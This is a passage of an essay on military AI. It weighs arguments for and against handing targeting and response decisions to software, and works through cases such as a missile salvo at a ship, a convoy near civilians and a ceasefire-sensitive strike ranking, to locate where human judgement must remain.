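4. So commanders must keep making some of these judgements themselves.

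Ringquist and Thompson help identify which judgements must stay human by quoting Aristotle's remark that people deliberate "not about ends but about means". A commander who set only the aim, such as keeping the strait open, and let software choose between jamming and bombing would therefore give up the part of the decision that develops judgement. Ringquist and Thompson also use Aristotle's term *akrasia*, weakness of will, for the temptation to take the quick, technically correct answer when one knows one ought to think.

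An opponent of premise 1 could say that officers can practise on simulated cases, and that software could give them 50 crises in a week instead of one in a career. An opponent of premise 2 could say that the same software might do the arithmetic and leave officers more time for difficult choices. These are good reasons to think skill need not decline, but they depend on armies setting aside time for practice. Officers in a simulation also know that nobody will die. The argument therefore supports regular practice on real decisions, but it does not show that a human must make the judgement in every case.

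### Machines may make fewer mistakes

The best-known case for delegation comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. As Simpson and Müller summarise it, armies may use autonomous weapons so long as fewer lives would be lost than if humans did the fighting. Spelled out, it says:

1. Frightened, tired and angry people make mistakes and commit crimes in war.
2. A machine has no fear or anger, and engineers can make one that errs less than people do.
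3. Armies should use whichever method costs fewer lives.
4. So they should delegate wherever machines do better.

Premise 1 is true, but some soldiers hold their fire out of pity, which is also an emotion. The reply is that an army cannot rely on pity, but it can tell a machine to wait until the enemy shoots, because losing the machine costs only money. Staff officers in a headquarters are rarely frightened, so for decision-support software the argument depends mainly on tiredness and overwork.

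The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes premise 2 more precise in *The Fetishization of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He would allow an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. He writes that this may be decades away or may never happen for close fighting in dense cities, which he contrasts with combat in the air and at sea. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a response to his work, objects that the law was designed around human abilities and limits. It also argues that machines deserve scrutiny for changing the role of the people who decide, even if they do not decide as people do. Heller's test is still more useful than a general claim about machines or humans, because an army could run it by having soldiers and software judge the same cases, separately for each kind of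 fighting.

Simpson and Müller reject premise 3, although they also defend autonomous weapons. They think the distribution of risk matters as well as the total. Suppose a raid by marines would kill four marines and eight villagers, and a raid by robots would kill ten villagers. The robots would reduce the deaths from 12 to 10, but only by moving danger from the marines to the villagers. They believe some autonomous weapons will distribute risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate the weapons' design for that purpose.

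### A slower side loses

1. The side that decides and acts faster has an advantage.
2. Human review makes a force slower.
3. So a force that keeps human review will lose to one that drops it.
4. So armies must drop it, or cut it down to almost nothing.

Sparrow thought this pressure was so strong that a rule requiring human approval would not last. Weapons and sensors keep getting faster, and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator. He wrote that once one country removes human oversight, every other country will have a powerful incentive to follow.

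A few seconds can decide some engagements. Missile defence is the clearest case, and air combat may become another. Wood and colleagues describe a test in which software from the German company Helsing flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one, with a person aboard to supervise. A drone's link to its operator matters most in the last part of its flight, and Ukrainian companies now sell modules that, if jamming cuts the signal, keep the drone on the target a person has already chosen.

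Most decisions in a headquarters are not like this. An airfield cannot move, for example, and the commander in the strait has hours to choose a response.

Premise 2 also looks weaker once one adds up the time each step takes. Suppose finding and identifying a launcher takes an hour, planning the strike 40 minutes, review ten minutes and the flight half an hour, for a total of 140 minutes. If software cuts the finding and the planning to five minutes each, the strike takes 50 minutes. Cutting the review to one minute would save only nine more. Even if the review doubled to 20 minutes, the strike would take an hour, less than half the original 140 minutes. The aircraft could also take off during the review and turn back if officers reject the target, so the review might add no time.

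A force with enough reviewers can attack many targets in a day without rushing the review. The time that AI saves can go to deliberation, but commanders have reasons to use it to attack more targets instead. In the Iran campaign, the hours that Maven reportedly saved did not go into a closer look at the site in Minab. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that when a command measures success by the speed and number of strikes, judgement becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". A commander could prevent this by limiting the number of strikes that each reviewer may approve in a shift. Without such a limit, the saved time will probably not go to deliberation.

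The argument is strongest when both sides are trying to destroy each other's launchers. If each has found the other's, a force that can strike in 41 minutes will destroy them before a force that needs an hour can strike back. Premise 3 holds only in this kind of duel, and even there a force that decides quickly but wrongly can waste a missile on a decoy.

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 also assumes that states cannot agree to give up an advantage. Simpson and Müller answer that many states did so when they banned anti-personnel mines. They add that a ban is easier before anyone depends on a weapon, which suggests that states have less time to act than it may seem. Advisory software is harder to ban than mines because outsiders cannot see how long a reviewer looked at a target.

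War on the Rocks also replies that democracies draw strength from alliances and public consent, which depend partly on restraint. This argument is plausible in a long war with many partners, but it will not persuade a captain who has a minute before a missile hits.

### Advice can widen what a commander considers

1. Staffs under pressure often consider only one real plan.
2. Software can quickly add others.
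3. A commander who compares several real plans chooses better.
4. So commanders should use software that proposes plans.

Premise 1 is well supported, since the US Army's planning handbook allows a commander who is very short of time to order only one course of action. Premise 2 holds only if the added plans differ in kind. Marijan asks whether the technology could gradually narrow the range of options people consider acceptable, which would be the opposite of the intended effect.

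The objection to premise 3 is that extra options can overwhelm people, as they did in some of the Marine Corps University games. Limiting the software to three or four distinct plans would avoid most of this. The argument is compatible with all the others in this section, because the software only proposes plans and a person makes every decision.

### Where in the process the judgement must sit

People who agree that a human must decide may still disagree about when. The philosopher Peter Asaro and some others want an operator to decide shortly before each attack. The scholar Mark Roorda thinks control can be sufficient without anyone involved in the attack itself, provided commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda, because a person can control something from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that present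 procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand the weapons well enough to predict their behaviour.

A commander or staff officer can exercise judgement at five steps:

- **Setting aims and limits.** Someone decides what the operation is for and which places, weapons and risks are off limits.
- **Accepting the description.** Someone decides that the picture on the screen is true enough to act on.
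- **Choosing the response.** Someone decides whether to strike, jam, reroute, wait or negotiate.
- **Approving the target.** Someone makes the engagement decision.
- **Escalating or stopping.** Someone decides whether to widen the fight, continue it or end it.

| Position | Aims and limits | Description | Response | Target | Escalating or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody must answer for a death | Yes | Yes, by someone who knows the software's limits | Yes | Yes, or earlier if the commander can foresee what the weapon will attack | Yes |
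| The person killed is owed a human decision | No | No | No | Yes, for each person killed | No |
| War produces new situations | Yes | Yes | If the situation is unusual | If the situation is unusual | Yes |
| Unused judgement fades | Yes | Often enough to stay practised | Often enough to stay practised | Often enough to stay practised | Yes |
| Machines may err less | Yes | Only where people err less | No clear answer | Only where people err less | No clear answer |
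| A slower side loses | Yes | Not if seconds decide | Not if seconds decide | Not if seconds decide | Yes, except in immediate defence |
| Advice widens the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Public debate is mostly about the "Target" column, where the positions also differ most. A headquarters could satisfy the dignity argument while letting software choose every response and decide when to escalate, as long as a person looked carefully at each target. The argument from fewer mistakes is inconclusive about responses, because officers can check afterwards whether a truck was a launcher but not whether bombing was wiser than jamming.

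The description matters more than its place in the table suggests, because a mistake in it, as at Minab, can spoil every later judgement, even if the officers are careful.

### A missile salvo at a ship

If eight missiles will reach a ship in less than a minute, the crew cannot approve each interception in time. The dignity argument does not apply, because nobody is aboard a missile. The responsibility argument allows automatic fire if the captain switched the system on knowing how often it errs and which other aircraft were nearby. Automatic fire probably passes Heller's test too, since software is likely to do better than people at this task. On all three views, then, the captain may delegate the choice of targets.

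The captain still has to make judgements before and after the ship fires automatically at incoming missiles. A captain who takes the ship close to an airport with automatic fire switched on has created much of the danger, and he did not have to make that decision in seconds. Once the missiles are gone, a program may rank a strike on the launch site as the best response. Even if another salvo could follow in ten minutes, the captain has time to ask whether the people who fired acted on orders and whether hitting them would start a war.

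### A brief chance to strike a convoy near civilians

Software reports that three trucks are carrying missiles towards a town. They will reach it in six minutes and disappear among the houses. An officer can check the report in four minutes by calling a second observer and looking at older video.

Suppose that of 100 such reports, 90 are correct and ten describe trucks carrying families who have fled the fighting. If the officer approves every strike at once, aircraft hit all 100 convoys. If the officer checks each report first, he or she catches seven of the ten mistakes but also wrongly rejects strikes on nine missile convoys. In a fifth of the cases where the officer still approves a strike, the trucks reach the town during the delay. Aircraft then hit about 65 missile convoys and two carrying families. Checking therefore saves about eight convoys of families and lets 25 more missile convoys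 escape, or about three for each convoy of families saved.

The speed argument favours striking at once if the missiles would sink ships the same night. The duty of precautions favours checking first, because the check takes four minutes and six are available. If a program could check instantly and as accurately as a person, aircraft would hit 81 missile convoys and three carrying families, which would be a strong case for delegating the check. But this setting is close to those where Heller doubts that machines will soon match people, so an army would have to show the program's accuracy in tests near towns, not in a desert.

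A commander can also decide part of this in advance, for example by forbidding strikes within 300 metres of the market. The officer then only has to check the facts in those four minutes. The commander should also decide what happens if jamming cuts the link to a drone on its way to the trucks. On this road the drone should abandon the attack, because a bus could pull alongside the trucks and nobody could call the drone off. Over empty desert it might reasonably continue.

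### A ranking that puts restraint last

War on the Rocks describes a case in which intelligence has located an enemy commander in a compound. He is responsible for scores of coalition deaths, and a strike would be lawful. But he is also talking to a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a secret channel, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. He then prepares to leave for an unknown place. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out.

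Suppose a program gives the strike 67 points, an attempt to capture him 55, following him 48, and letting him go 30. Letting him go comes last because the program scores only the next two days and has no information about the talks, which very few people know of. If a ceasefire were worth 500 points on the same scale, letting him go would equal the strike once it raised the chance of a ceasefire by about seven percentage points. No one can measure that chance so precisely, but a person who knows about the talks can at least consider it.

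Most of the other arguments help little here. Human approval of the target would satisfy the dignity argument even if the strike were a terrible decision. The legal standard for delegation cannot settle the matter because both choices are lawful. Speed matters somewhat because the man is about to leave, but letting him go is one of the options and not necessarily a failure. The novelty argument applies directly because no training data contains these talks. The responsibility argument also applies, because the relatives of anyone who dies in a longer war could reasonably ask who chose to end the talks.

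A human must therefore decide how to describe the situation, which response to choose and whether to escalate. The officer who approves the target may be the wrong person to make these decisions. The decisions should go to somebody who knows about the talks, has read the whole list of responses and can ask what the scores leave out.

The person who decides whether to strike also needs some protection. If he orders the strike and the talks collapse, he can blame the ranking, but if he lets the target go and an attack follows, he has no such excuse. The headquarters could make the two choices more equal by requiring the same short written explanation for each.
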